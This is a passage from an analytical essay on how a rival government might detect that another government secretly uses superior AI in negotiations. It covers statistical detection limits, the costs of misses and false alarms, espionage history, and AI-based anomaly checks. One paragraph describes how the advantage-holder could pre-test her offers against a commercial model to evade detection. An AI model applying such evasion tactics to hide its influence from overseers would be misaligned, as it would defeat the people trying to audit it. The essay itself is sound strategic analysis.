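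A chess official can also list every legal move, but the neighbour can't see the offers the minister rejected or know what her coalition partners would accept. A poor offer may therefore have been the best one open to her.

The rival's biggest problem is that it has no reliable way to tell good decisions from bad ones. Suppose secret AI raises the share of good decisions a government makes from 50% to 80%. With a perfect judge, the rival could detect this from about 15 decisions. But if it uses an AI judge that is right only 60% of the time, the share marked "good" rises only from 50% to 56%, and the rival needs about 430 decisions. The judge might be even less accurate, since nobody has shown that language models can grade diplomacy.

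### What mistakes cost

The neighbour can reasonably act before it is certain. If a precaution costs *R* and would prevent a loss of *L* if the suspicion is true, it is worth taking when the probability exceeds *R* ÷ *L*. Suppose moving all discussion of gas to closed rooms costs $15 million and would save $55 million if the minister is exploiting the calls. This is worth doing once the probability passes 27%. In the earlier example, the probability is 25% after the first sign, which isn't quite enough, and 30% after both, which is. If the minister could still do half the damage with old recordings, the precaution would save only half as much, and the threshold would rise to 55%. Breaking off the talks might cost more than the minister's advantage does, in which case even certainty wouldn't justify it.

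A rival that misses a real advantage keeps suffering losses because it sees no reason to change its behaviour. Hanssen spied on and off for more than 20 years and betrayed dozens of American sources, at least three of whom were executed. A lead in AI would probably end much sooner, though a bad treaty the rival signed during that time could last for decades.

False alarms can also do harm. Officials who stop using the phone work more slowly and share less with colleagues who need to know. A government that thinks it is years behind might rush unreliable AI into service, and its rivals might respond by speeding up their own programmes. In a military crisis, a leader who wrongly believes that the enemy can predict every move might attack early, while surprise still seems possible.

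The neighbour can also create the evidence it is looking for. If it starts a crash AI programme, the minister's government may tighten security, which the neighbour could take as confirmation. Zlotnick gives an example of evidence that can mislead in this way. In 1962 President Kennedy publicly warned against placing Soviet missiles in Cuba. An analyst who mechanically counted these warnings as a sign that missiles were coming would have ignored that they were meant to keep the missiles out.

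A false alarm and a miss can also happen together. Hanssen resumed spying in 1999 while the FBI was wrongly pursuing Kelley, whom the CIA suspended for about a year and a half. Fear of false alarms had also helped Hanssen. After an earlier spy's arrest in 1994, FBI managers proposed random lie-detector tests, but their superiors refused, largely because the tests might implicate innocent people.

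Even a correct suspicion does little good if the rival gets the cause wrong. In 1941 German naval staff proposed cutting off most of the offices that received U-boat messages, according to the Naval Submarine League. This might have stopped a traitor, but not the British codebreakers.

### Would a rival's own AI help?

AI could give the neighbour a better idea of what is normal. Keren notes that researchers have trained models to predict the moves of human chess players at different levels, so officials can look for departures from ordinary play as well as for perfect moves. The neighbour could give a commercial model everything that was public on the day of an offer and ask it 1,000 times what the minister would do. If 300 answers matched her offer, she could have thought of it without a secret advantage. If none did, the minister might only have been stubborn, but the neighbour would have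 a reason to investigate.

AI also makes it practical to study thousands of small decisions, such as customs checks and routine purchases, where patterns appear first. It could design many different planted facts and track who received each one. It can also reread the neighbour's records of past talks. A rival that catches up after ten months could assess the minister's old decisions using AI as good as hers was at the time. This might reveal an advantage that nobody could see while she was using it, but she would have signed the contracts by then.

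Until the neighbour catches up, however, its AI will be weaker than the decision-makers it assesses, whereas a chess official's engine is much stronger than the players. A weaker AI may classify an excellent decision as an error because it fails to identify its benefits.

If both sides can buy the same commercial model, the minister can also run the neighbour's test first. She can ask the model the same question 1,000 times and avoid any offer that almost never appears in its answers. She would lose some of her most unusual options but could still choose the best of the ordinary-looking ones. The neighbour can make this harder by keeping its test secret.

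Searching for more patterns also produces more false ones. If an AI system checks 10,000 possible patterns with a 1% false-alarm rate, it will find about 100 that mean nothing. The neighbour could look for patterns in half of the records and test them in the other half, but it has records of too few major negotiations to split this way.

AI is therefore likely to help a rival most with frequent, well-recorded decisions and with cases it can re-examine years later. While the lead lasts, AI probably helps the holder more than the rival in rare negotiations, because the holder can use better AI to hide its choices than the rival has to examine them.
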